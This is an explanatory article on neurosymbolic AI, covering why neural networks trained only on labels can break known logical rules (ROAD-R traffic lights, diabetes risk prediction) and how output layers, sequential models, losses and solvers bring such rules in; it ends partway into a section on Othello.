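# Neural networks, labels and logical rules: what training data fails to teach, and how neurosymbolic methods supply it

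## Labels, rules and the neurosymbolic argument

Neurosymbolic AI is a research field that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit statements such as logical formulas. Much of the case for it rests on an objection to how networks are usually trained. Training data supply correct answers, or labels, one example at a time, but omit the general rules that make some combinations of answers impossible, even when the people training the network know those rules. Advocates conclude that networks trained this way generalise worse than they could and can't be relied on to obey known rules. Some recent experiments go against that conclusion, and judging it requires a little machine learning and logic.

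### Training on labels

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the standard arrangement, as Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes it, input units stand for things like pixels or words, hidden layers transform them, and output units give the answer. Supervised training pairs each input with a label, for example the image of a handwritten digit with the label "2". The network computes an output, and a loss function turns the mismatch between output and label into a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

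w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Training repeats this update over the whole set of examples, usually many times.

An object in a street scene has several correct labels at once, unlike a handwritten digit, which has only one. Finding them all is called multi-label classification. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which boxes mark the road users and traffic lights. Each box has a subset of 41 labels, which describe what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. A network for this task outputs a separate number between 0 and 1 for each label. The user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the prediction includes every label whose number exceeds it.

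Suppose such a network receives an image of one traffic light and outputs Red = 0.8 and Green = 0.6. The two numbers need not add up to 1, because the network scores each label as a separate yes-or-no question. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts that the light is both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows this error in a video-recognition network, which correctly labelled a traffic light red and then, one frame later, labelled the same light both red and green.

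If the light is in fact red, the labels are Red = 1 and Green = 0. The usual loss for multi-label tasks, binary cross-entropy, adds up one penalty per label:

L = −ln(0.8) − ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.14

Training lowers this sum by pushing Red towards 1 and Green towards 0. Each term concerns a single label rather than the combination.

### Reading a rule

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false and with the connectives that join them. "Not" (¬) reverses a statement. "And" (∧) is true when both parts are true, and "or" (∨) when at least one is. The rule for the traffic light is ¬(Red ∧ Green), "not both Red and Green", and it excludes one of the four possible cases:

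| Red | Green | Red ∧ Green | ¬(Red ∧ Green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| true | true | true | **false** |

The same rule can also be written as ¬Red ∨ ¬Green, which means that at least one of the two labels is absent. An implication, A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as ¬A ∨ B. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) illustrates the two most common kinds of rule with fish. Shark → Fish places one label under another in a hierarchy, while Shark → ¬Trout makes two labels mutually exclusive. The traffic-light rule is of the second kind, since it can be written as Red → ¬Green.

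A clause consists of statements, or negated statements, joined by "or". Any propositional formula can be rewritten as a set of clauses that must all hold, and many solvers (programs that search for solutions to a set of constraints) take their input in that form. For this reason the ROAD-R team wrote its 243 rules as clauses. Of these, 214 express mutual exclusion, like the one for red and green. Others are longer, such as "If something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist", which becomes ¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist.

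An assignment marks every statement true or false, and it satisfies a set of clauses if it makes at least one part of each clause true. A network's prediction is an assignment to the labels. A prediction is admissible if it satisfies every rule, so {Red, Green}, for example, is inadmissible. With 41 labels there are 2⁴¹ possible predictions, about 2.2 trillion. Giunchiglia and colleagues counted 4,985,868 that satisfy all 243 rules, or roughly one in 440,000.

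Each rule had to hold for every labelled box in the dataset. This excluded "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which is good advice that real pedestrians ignore. It also excluded "nothing can move towards and move away at once", which is true of the world, because some of the human-made labels contradicted it by mistake.

Changing the threshold does not cure the problem. Raising it to 0.7 removes Green from the example, but a light with outputs of 0.9 for Red and 0.8 for Green would still get both labels. A threshold of 1 leaves no labels at all, which breaks two ROAD-R rules that require some label to be present: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A threshold of 0 turns every label on and breaks all 214 exclusions.

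### The argument in three claims

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, list six limitations of purely neural models:

1. Structured reasoning: networks struggle with hierarchical or composite reasoning and with telling causes from correlations.
2. Data requirements: they need large datasets, which many applications lack.
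3. Knowledge integration: they do not easily take in expert or common-sense knowledge.
4. Explainability: people cannot readily see how a network reached a prediction.
5. Guarantees: a network may predict outcomes that violate constraints.
6. Distribution drift: performance falls when the environment differs from the training data.

The first five had already appeared in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures* (Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Belle co-wrote. Both lists summarise earlier work and report no new experiments. The entries on knowledge integration and guarantees contain the argument about rules, which is easier to test as three separate claims: labels do not determine the rule, ordinary training has no place to state a rule, and a trained network is therefore not guaranteed to obey it.

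**Labels do not determine the rule.** In 1997, the cognitive scientist Marcus trained small three-layer networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied even numbers correctly, including some that were not in the training data, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, they would produce 14. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the training data fitted "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end in 0" equally well. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between their training examples and do not extrapolate beyond them. He conceded that his networks were much simpler than those of 2018, but argued that the newer ones had the same weakness.

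ROAD-R reports that six leading video networks, tested on road scenes, were "not able to learn the requirements just from the data points", since more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule.

Any finite set of examples is compatible with more than one rule, whether the learner is a human or a machine. The stronger claim that networks in practice fail to learn rules from examples has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence is mixed. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated logical formulas together with data that satisfied them. On tasks with true-or-false outputs, a sequential model that never received the formula had the best accuracy of the methods they compared, and its outputs almost never violated the formula.

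**Ordinary training has no place to state a rule.** The cross-entropy loss above has a term for each label but none for ¬(Red ∧ Green). In their survey, Giunchiglia and colleagues call neural networks "domain-agnostic in most cases", meaning that they often make no use of what people already know about the problem. Marcus had made the same complaint, citing a network that was trained to predict how towers of blocks fall without being given Newton's laws. In their paper on requirements, Giunchiglia and colleagues attribute this omission to the way engineers organise the work. In the standard pipeline, engineers collect data, then build, train, test and deploy a model, and often the only requirement they set is good performance on a chosen metric.

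Engineers do build some prior knowledge into networks. Convolution, the standard design for image recognition, builds in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by 17 researchers in the field, classes this as an implicit use of knowledge, along with augmenting the training data by well-chosen transformations. So the claim is about explicit rules, and more about customary practice than about what networks cannot do. Belle and Marcus themselves say only that networks do not "easily" support the integration of knowledge.

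A trained network does not guarantee that its outputs will satisfy a given constraint. Belle and Marcus argue that this is because a network computes probabilities over possible outcomes, and can assign a high probability to an outcome that breaks the constraint. Even accurate networks can have this problem, as the paper on requirements shows with an example from medicine. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Yet if a hospital trains a separate classifier for each period, nothing forces their outputs to be consistent, and the predicted ten-year risk can be lower.

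Test results cannot guarantee that a network will follow a rule, since one that breaks no rules on a million images might still break one on the next. The near-zero violations in the experiment by Buleshnyi and colleagues therefore count against the ambitious claim about learning but do not refute the claim about guarantees. The "therefore" linking those two claims is also weaker than it looks. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a trained network may still violate knowledge written into its loss, while a check on the output can enforce a rule that played no part in training.

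All of this is consistent with networks having logic-like structure inside. Smolensky (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the internal representations of several networks, including large language models, with equations that build symbolic structures, and the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. This counts against a sharp divide between neurons and symbols, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a particular network will respect a particular rule. Belle and Marcus also argue that larger models and more data will not remove the limitations they list, a dispute that is mainly about language models.

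### Where the field came from

The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the idea back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which predates the field of AI. For decades afterwards, the logical side of AI developed largely on its own. In Belle and Marcus's account, it began with John McCarthy's proposal for programs that would reason about everyday matters in formal logic. This approach struggled with incomplete knowledge, facts that were only probably true, and raw sensory data too large for logical formulas to describe. Statistical relational learning, which combines logic with probability, handled uncertainty but still scaled poorly.

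The early hybrids built rules into the structure of the network. KBANN, which Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell introduced in 1989, turned the facts in a set of rules into input units, the intermediate conclusions into hidden units and the final conclusions into output units. It then added spare units, perturbed the weights slightly and trained the network on data. CIL²P, a system from 1999, could handle rules that feed back into one another, which KBANN could not. Some researchers also wanted to extract rules from the trained network. An early survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, organises the field around this cycle of putting knowledge into a network, training it and extracting knowledge from it.

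The field has had its own workshop since 2005, but the one-word name "neurosymbolic" is more recent. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb adopted it in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) to mark the field's maturity. A public debate in Montréal the year before, between Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had drawn attention to hybrid systems. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also describe a newer approach that translates logic into the loss function and leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, still describe integration at the scale of real applications as an open challenge.

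### Where a rule can enter

Logic can play two roles in these systems, and *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) treats this distinction as one of the most basic in the field. A formula can act as a constraint that only excludes combinations, such as ¬(Red ∧ Green), or as a step in a program that derives new facts from old ones. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024) give an example of the second role in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, where a burglary sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm sounds and she hears it. Current methods put either kind of rule in four main places.

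The rule can be added to the training loss as a penalty that grows when the outputs for Red and Green are both high. The rule is then a soft constraint, which training encourages but the finished network may still break. However, the network can learn from the rule and may predict better as a result.

The rules can be put in a logic program that computes the final answer from the basic concepts the network recognises. In the standard example, the network recognises two handwritten digits and the program adds them. Only the sum is labelled, so the network has to learn to recognise the digits from the sums alone. DeepProbLog (2018) trains the network this way by using its outputs as probabilities in the program and passing the gradient back through the program.

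*At the output*, a solver or an added layer replaces a prediction that breaks the rule with a nearby one that satisfies it. Dropping either label from {Red, Green} is enough, and the scores favour dropping Green. The rule is now a hard constraint that every output satisfies. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that this suits a company that already owns a network and cannot or does not want to change it, but the network learns nothing from a correction applied only afterwards. Their best model combined a penalty in the loss with a correction at the output.

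Some methods keep the logical rules in outside tools. A language model writes a program or a logical formula and hands it to an interpreter, a solver or a proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proposes steps of a mathematical proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Chiatti and colleagues warn that in general tool use a correct tool is not enough, because models often can't be relied on to pick the right tool or to use its output properly.

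## What training on labels conveys about a rule

Adding a rule by hand is worthwhile only if the network doesn't learn it through ordinary training. A single step of gradient descent on the traffic-light example shows how much of the rule the labels convey.

### One gradient step

For n labels, binary cross-entropy is

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the correct value of label i (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the network's output for it. No term contains both Red and Green.

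The last layer of the network computes a raw score zᵢ for each label, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)) squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to a score is then simply the output minus the label:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

In the example, the outputs were Red = 0.8 and Green = 0.6, and the light was red. The gradient is −0.2 for Red's score and +0.6 for Green's. A step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores, raises Red's output to 0.83 and lowers Green's to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is now {Red}, which is admissible.

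The step removed the violation without using the rule. Green's score fell by 0.6 because Green's label was 0, and it would have fallen by the same amount if Red's output had been 0.01. The loss also adds no extra penalty for an inadmissible combination. Outputs of Red = 0.4 and Green = 0.2 give an empty prediction, which is wrong but admissible, and their loss is 1.14, the same as for the inadmissible {Red, Green}.

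In practice, training adjusts weights rather than scores, and both outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Correcting the Red score can therefore change the Green score too. The network can learn the rule indirectly if it relies on a single feature, such as which lamp is brighter, that raises one score and lowers the other. A network that got every label right would also obey every rule, because the correct labels do, so the rules matter on the inputs where the network is wrong or unsure.

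The data reflects the rule only in that no example has both Red and Green. A dataset would need almost five million boxes, each with a different set of labels, to show every combination that the ROAD-R rules allow. Any smaller dataset lacks allowed combinations too, and the labels alone do not show whether a missing combination is forbidden or just rare.

### Many functions fit the same labels

Suppose every training image shows a clear, well-lit traffic light. One function labels all of them correctly and never outputs both red and green. Another gives the same outputs on those images but outputs both colours when sunlight catches the unlit green lens. The two functions have the same training loss, and the same accuracy on any test set without such glare. Marcus's networks were trained only on even numbers, so more than one function fit their training data too.

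The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average dropped to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the distorted ones.

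Underspecified data don't favor the right rule over the alternatives, which distinguishes them from misleading data, a better-known problem in which the data favor a wrong rule. As an example of misleading data, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Underspecification remains a problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons of medical-imaging models need stronger evidence because results vary with the random seed.

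A later experiment used explicit logical rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted all one million training examples. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires the parentheses to pair up properly, so it labels ")(" false. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same type as the training examples.

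The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings for which the rules disagree. Most models fell into two clusters, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed and on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Some one-layer models followed neither rule and used only the first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Stronger weight decay did not consistently favour one rule, so an engineer could not have predicted which rule a model would learn from a general preference for simplicity.

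More data of the same kind would not have distinguished the two rules, since every example fitted both. In other cases more data does help. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on two-colour pictures of 36 pixels. The pixels were divided into groups, each of which had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. With groups of three, about 16.8 million pictures obey the rule, and the training set held 4,096 of them. A generator could fit those examples by learning the rule or by memorising the pictures, and memorising gives the lowest training loss. Even so, the generators first produced new pictures that obeyed the rule, and began to copy training pictures only much later.

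Whether the generators first learned the rule or memorised the examples depended on the rule and on the amount of data. For groups of two to four pixels, each extra pixel made the rule take about ten times longer to learn. For groups of nine or more, the generators did not learn it within a million steps. For groups of six, they memorised the examples first when given 1,024 or 2,048 of them, but learned the rule first when given 4,000 or more. But they quickly learned to put an exact number of pixels of one colour in the whole picture, although that rule involves all 36 pixels. "Exactly one of these labels" is a counting rule of this type, which suggests that many of the rules in this field are among the easier ones to learn from examples.

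### What independent outputs cannot express

Some errors remain however much data there is. Suppose glare hides which lamp is lit, so that red and green are equally likely and the light is certainly showing one of them. Half of the training images that look like this have the label Red, and the other half Green. The average loss for Red alone is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The same holds for Green. A network with independent outputs gives each combination the product of the separate probabilities:

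| Combination | True probability | Best independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 50% | 25% |
| Green only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |

Half of the probability is on combinations of labels that never occur. Having both labels breaks the rule, while having neither obeys it but is wrong here. Training on more images only reinforces 0.5 as the right probability for each label.

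If a network predicts independently whether a traffic light's red and green lamps are on, the probability it gives to both being on is the product of its two outputs. It can rule out "both" only if one of those outputs is exactly 0. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses a traffic light as its main example and proves a general version of this result. A network with independent outputs satisfies a constraint with certainty only if it is certain of enough labels to make the constraint true whatever the other labels are. Under glare, the network would have to be certain that the red lamp is off or that the green lamp is off, with no evidence for either.

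The size of the error has a formula. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The total correlation of a set of labels Y, given the input x, is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole combination:

C(Y | x) = Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | x) − H(Y | x)

Under glare, Red and Green each have one bit of uncertainty, but the pair also has only one, because knowing either colour settles the other. So C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. *ParallelBench* (2025) cites a proof that no model with independent outputs can come closer than C to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the total error into C plus the errors in the separate outputs. Training can reduce those errors but not C.

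Both papers are about language models that save time by choosing several words at once. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates the result with a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". A model that picks the two words independently can produce "Harry Wars". Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* that the separate probabilities put bounds on C but do not determine it, so they do not show how serious the problem is. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would also be right for two unrelated lamps, each lit half the time, and then C would be 0.

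Whether the error reaches the final prediction depends on the rule. The true probabilities of two mutually exclusive labels add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. A network with accurate outputs and a threshold of 0.5 would therefore never predict {Red, Green}, even if its outputs were independent. The original outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, so at least one is inaccurate. But accurate outputs can still break rules that involve more labels. Suppose a distant vehicle has a 40% chance of being a car, 35% of being a bus and 25% of being a lorry. Even if the network outputs exactly these numbers, none passes the threshold, so the prediction breaks the rule that every box must have an agent.

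### Output layers with a rule built in

A different output layer removes the error. The most familiar alternative is the softmax, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

A digit classifier normally ends in a softmax with ten outputs, one per digit, and the user takes the most probable. This builds in the rule "exactly one digit" before training starts, and no training data can undo it. The traffic light needs three outputs, for red, green and neither. If "neither" has a score of 0, the scores that originally gave 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green give red 62%, green 23% and neither 15%. The network cannot predict "both" because it has no output for it.

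Giving a network one output for each admissible combination of labels becomes impractical when there are many labels. ROAD-R would need almost five million outputs just to cover its admissible combinations, and many of them would not be the right answer for any training example.

A sequential model avoids the explosion by predicting the labels one after another, each time taking the earlier ones into account. By the chain rule of probability,

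P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

and a product of this form can represent any dependence between the labels. Under glare, the model gives Red a probability of 0.5. It then gives Green a probability of 0 if Red is present and 1 if it is absent, which reproduces the true probabilities in the table.

In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) place a model of this kind on top of an ordinary network with independent outputs. Their loss is still a sum with one term per label, but the term for Green now depends on the value of Red. In every training example with Red = 1, the target for Green is 0. The absence of examples with both labels set to 1 is now a pattern that gradient descent can fit, with no change to the images or labels. In their tests, the model learned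 many constraints from labels alone.

Finding the most probable combination at prediction time can require checking exponentially many combinations, so Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues keep only the few most probable partial answers at each step. Keeping four worked about as well as keeping more.

A model can also average several independent distributions. Under glare, an equal average of one distribution that gives red a probability of 1 and another that gives green a probability of 1 gives exactly the right answer. But Van Krieken and colleagues show that the number of distributions needed can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

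In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) dispute that independence does much harm. They represented the two lamps by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. Two independent networks learned to recognise both lamps almost perfectly, provided the training data included pairs that broke the rule. A single network with a softmax over the four combinations did worse, favouring the same admissible combination for every admissible pair, because the labels never distinguished one admissible pair from another. Ordinary training avoids this weakness because it labels each lamp.

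In reply, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, accept that independent outputs can express the right answer when the input fully determines it, because the true probabilities are then all 0 or 1 and multiplying them loses nothing. They argue that independence becomes a limit when something blocks part of the view, as can happen to a self-driving car, and that assuming independence also makes it harder to detect when a network has learned the wrong concepts. The experiment used clear digits, so it does not test the case of glare.

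Neural networks can therefore absorb constraints. A softmax enforces one kind perfectly, and sequential models can represent the rest. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about neurosymbolic systems in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, where they call independence "a modelling choice". Part of the obstacle is the design of the output layer, which engineers can change without changing the training data.

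### Three reasons a network breaks a rule

A network that breaks a known rule may have failed in one of three ways, and arguments about neural networks often run them together.

Training data can fail to identify the rule, as with the parentheses, where counting and nesting both fitted every example. A larger model or more examples from the same source may not help. Engineers can instead add examples on which the candidate rules disagree, or state the rule explicitly. They can check for the problem by training several copies of the model with different seeds. If the copies agree on the test set but disagree on unfamiliar inputs, the training data did not determine how to handle those inputs.

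**The model could not represent the rule together with its uncertainty.** Typically, each label's probability is accurate but the probabilities of combinations are not. The remedy is a different output layer. More data does not help, and adding a penalty for breaking the rule may not either, because independent outputs can bring that penalty to zero only through false certainty about one of the labels.

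**The model learned the rule approximately.** A sequential model can make "both" extremely improbable, but a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 for a finite score, so some probability always remains. If a network breaks no rules on a million independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below three in a million, provided future images come from the same source. At 30 frames a second, that limit would still allow about one violation every three hours. More training may lower the rate, but guaranteeing compliance requires restricting the output itself. For their sequential model, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues used a solver that discards any partial answer that can't be completed without breaking a rule.

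## Whether trained networks obey rules they were never told

In published studies of trained networks, the share of predictions that break a rule ranges from zero to more than 99%. The figures vary partly because researchers define violations differently, and partly because the rules, data and networks differ.

### The 90% figure from ROAD-R

Before trying any remedies, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks on the ROAD-R labels alone. All six used the same detection system, 3D-RetinaNet, but differed in how they combined information from successive frames. The training labels contained no rule violations. The team then measured the share of predictions that violated the rules at nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. The share was lowest at 0.1, at about 90%, and reached 99% at 0.9. Better accuracy did not mean fewer violations. At a threshold of 0.5, all six networks labelled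 at least one traffic light both red and green.

Contradictions of that kind are only one way to break a rule. They break one of the 214 rules that exclude a pair of labels. The other 29 rules require some label to be present, and a prediction breaks them by leaving it out. Two of them demand an agent and, except for traffic lights, a location. The remaining 27 apply only when another label is present, such as the rule that a car must be doing something. Applying the published rules to six predictions gives these counts:

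| Predicted labels | Contradictions | Missing labels | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| car, moving towards | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| moving away | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| traffic light, red, green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pedestrian, cyclist, moving towards, pushing an object | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The "moving away" prediction comes from a master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R* (Packo, 2024). The box showed a pedestrian, and the network's output for "pedestrian" was 0.48, higher than for any other agent but just below the threshold of 0.5. The prediction broke three rules even though the highest-scoring agent label was correct. The pedestrian-cyclist prediction, also from the thesis, does contradict itself. The network gave 0.79 to "cyclist" and 0.56 to "pedestrian", two labels that exclude each other, so at least one of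 the numbers was inaccurate.

Giunchiglia and colleagues report that most predictions broke roughly two rules, the same number that an empty prediction breaks. This may mean that many of the predictions were empty or nearly empty, but other mixtures of errors would produce the same number.

The effect of the threshold is better evidence. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a prediction, so it cannot create a contradiction. But the overall violation rate rose by about nine percentage points as the threshold increased. If the team counted the same boxes at every threshold, missing labels must account for the entire rise. We still can't tell from this how many of the violations at 0.1 were contradictions.

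Packo retrained one of the six networks and did not count boxes with no predicted label. The labels for the official test videos were not public, so Packo trained the network on 15 of the other videos and tested it on three more. The violation rate was now lowest at thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.4 and rose on either side. Low thresholds let in too many labels that exclude each other, and high thresholds removed agents and locations that the rules require. The thesis shows the rates only in a plot, on a scale marked from 40% to 90%, so a large share of the predictions still broke a rule.

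Packo had no access to the code that produced the original count, but suggests that it may have included the empty boxes. This explanation fits how 3D-RetinaNet works. The detector starts from boxes of many sizes placed all over the image, far more than there are objects. Predicting no labels is correct for a box that contains no road user or traffic light, but if the count includes that box, the correct prediction breaks two rules.

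The headline figure also depends on the number of rules. With an average of two violations per prediction among 243 rules, the average rule held for more than 99% of predictions. If each rule failed independently 1% of the time, 91% of predictions would break at least one. A 99% rate is still unimpressive, because many of the rules are easy to satisfy. For instance, a prediction without the label "bus" cannot break any exclusion involving buses.

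A network may break a rule while describing the scene correctly. One of the rules is "A cyclist cannot brake", which was presumably kept because the dataset's definition of braking mentions a vehicle's brake lights. A network that describes a slowing cyclist as braking breaks this rule.

ROAD-R shows that networks with independent outputs make predictions that contradict rules that all their training labels satisfied, and that they often give incomplete descriptions. It does not show that 90% of their predictions are contradictory, and neither the original paper nor the thesis counts contradictions separately. A different output layer would have prevented some of the violations. Of the 214 exclusions, 45 cover every possible pair of the ten agent labels. Together with the rule that requires an agent, they require exactly one agent. A softmax over the ten agents would satisfy all 46 rules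 automatically.

### Risk that falls over a longer period

The diabetes example produced an even higher violation rate with a single rule. In their paper on requirements, Giunchiglia and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a health study that enrolled around 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. They selected participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes. They then trained ten separate classifiers to predict, from 18 features of each person, the risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten.

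Logistic regression and random forests, two older methods, broke the rule at least once for about 20% of patients by predicting a lower risk for a longer period. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, each did so for over 99% of patients.

XGBoost showed the same fault, so it is not limited to neural networks. Each classifier saw the labels for only one period, so the experiment does not test whether a network can learn the rule from labels.

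The count also treats a tiny fall in predicted risk the same as a large one. There are nine steps between ten periods, and if the risk had a 40% chance of falling at each step, 99% of patients would have at least one fall. The paper acknowledges that the direct harm in this example is probably limited. A single model could be built so that its predictions always follow the rule. It would predict the additional risk for each year, with negative values ruled out, and add up those amounts.

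### Eleven datasets with few violations

A fairer test is to train one model on all the labels and count how often it breaks the rules. In their 2025 study of sequential models, Buleshnyi and colleagues ran this test on 11 datasets with 6 to 174 labels and 1 to 344 rules. They first trained a plain network with independent outputs, without giving it the rules. It broke at least one rule in 20.0% of predictions on the Image dataset, 16.7% on Scene, 10.7% on Emotions and 10.1% on Yeast. The rate was 0.1% on two other datasets and zero on the remaining five.

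On the four datasets where the plain network had trouble, the sequential model's violation rate was zero or close to it. It also predicted the entire label set correctly more often, for example 35% of the time instead of 26% on Emotions and 70% instead of 62% on Scene. Adding a solver to enforce the rules made almost no difference to its accuracy.

The exception was Cal500, a collection of songs with 174 labels each. There, 3.6% of the sequential model's predictions broke a rule, and none of the plain network's did. But neither model predicted all the labels correctly for any song.

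A network may also break no rules simply because the rules are easy to satisfy. In the Medical dataset, every rule has the form "if this label, then that one". A prediction with no labels satisfies all such rules, but it breaks two of the rules in ROAD-R. A network that predicts too few labels can therefore look reliable on Medical and unreliable on ROAD-R. Buleshnyi and colleagues caution that many of the rules in their test are very simple and that the datasets are small.

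### Learning arithmetic exactly

A low violation rate doesn't show that a network has learned a rule exactly. Modular addition allows a stricter test because it has few possible inputs. Adding two numbers modulo 97 means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on part of the table for operations like this one. The networks received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication of their order or size. One run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training examples right within about 1,000 steps, but did badly on the other half. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

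Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and it used a handful of different values of k. It then combined the two angles through a standard identity:

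cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c was, in effect, a sum of terms like cos(w(a + b − c)). Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of full turns. This method works for every pair, including those that were not in the training data. A researcher can also run all 12,769 pairs through the network, and if every answer is correct, the test guarantees that the network obeys the rule.

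Power and colleagues found that their networks needed many more training steps when the training data covered less of the table. The networks did not learn every formula this way. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed on unseen pairs even when trained on 95% of the table.

Logic circuits give another example of failure. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) built random five-layer circuits that turn one string of 32 bits into another. Each node either copies a bit or combines two or three bits with a simple operation such as "and" or "or". The networks trained on between 128 and 512 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. With ordinary gradient descent, accuracy on new inputs showed no sign of reaching 100% within a million steps.

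The examples did contain enough information to identify a circuit. Elser and Lal estimate that slightly more than 128 are enough for a learner that knows what kind of circuit to look for. Their own training method replaces the loss with a set of constraints that favour networks of simple gates. With more than 256 examples, its accuracy appeared to be approaching 100%. Their gradient-trained network was a standard baseline without refinements, so a more refined one might do better. But the comparison shows that a network can fail to learn a rule even when its training data are enough to identify it.

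### Legal moves in Othello

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on all the moves before it.

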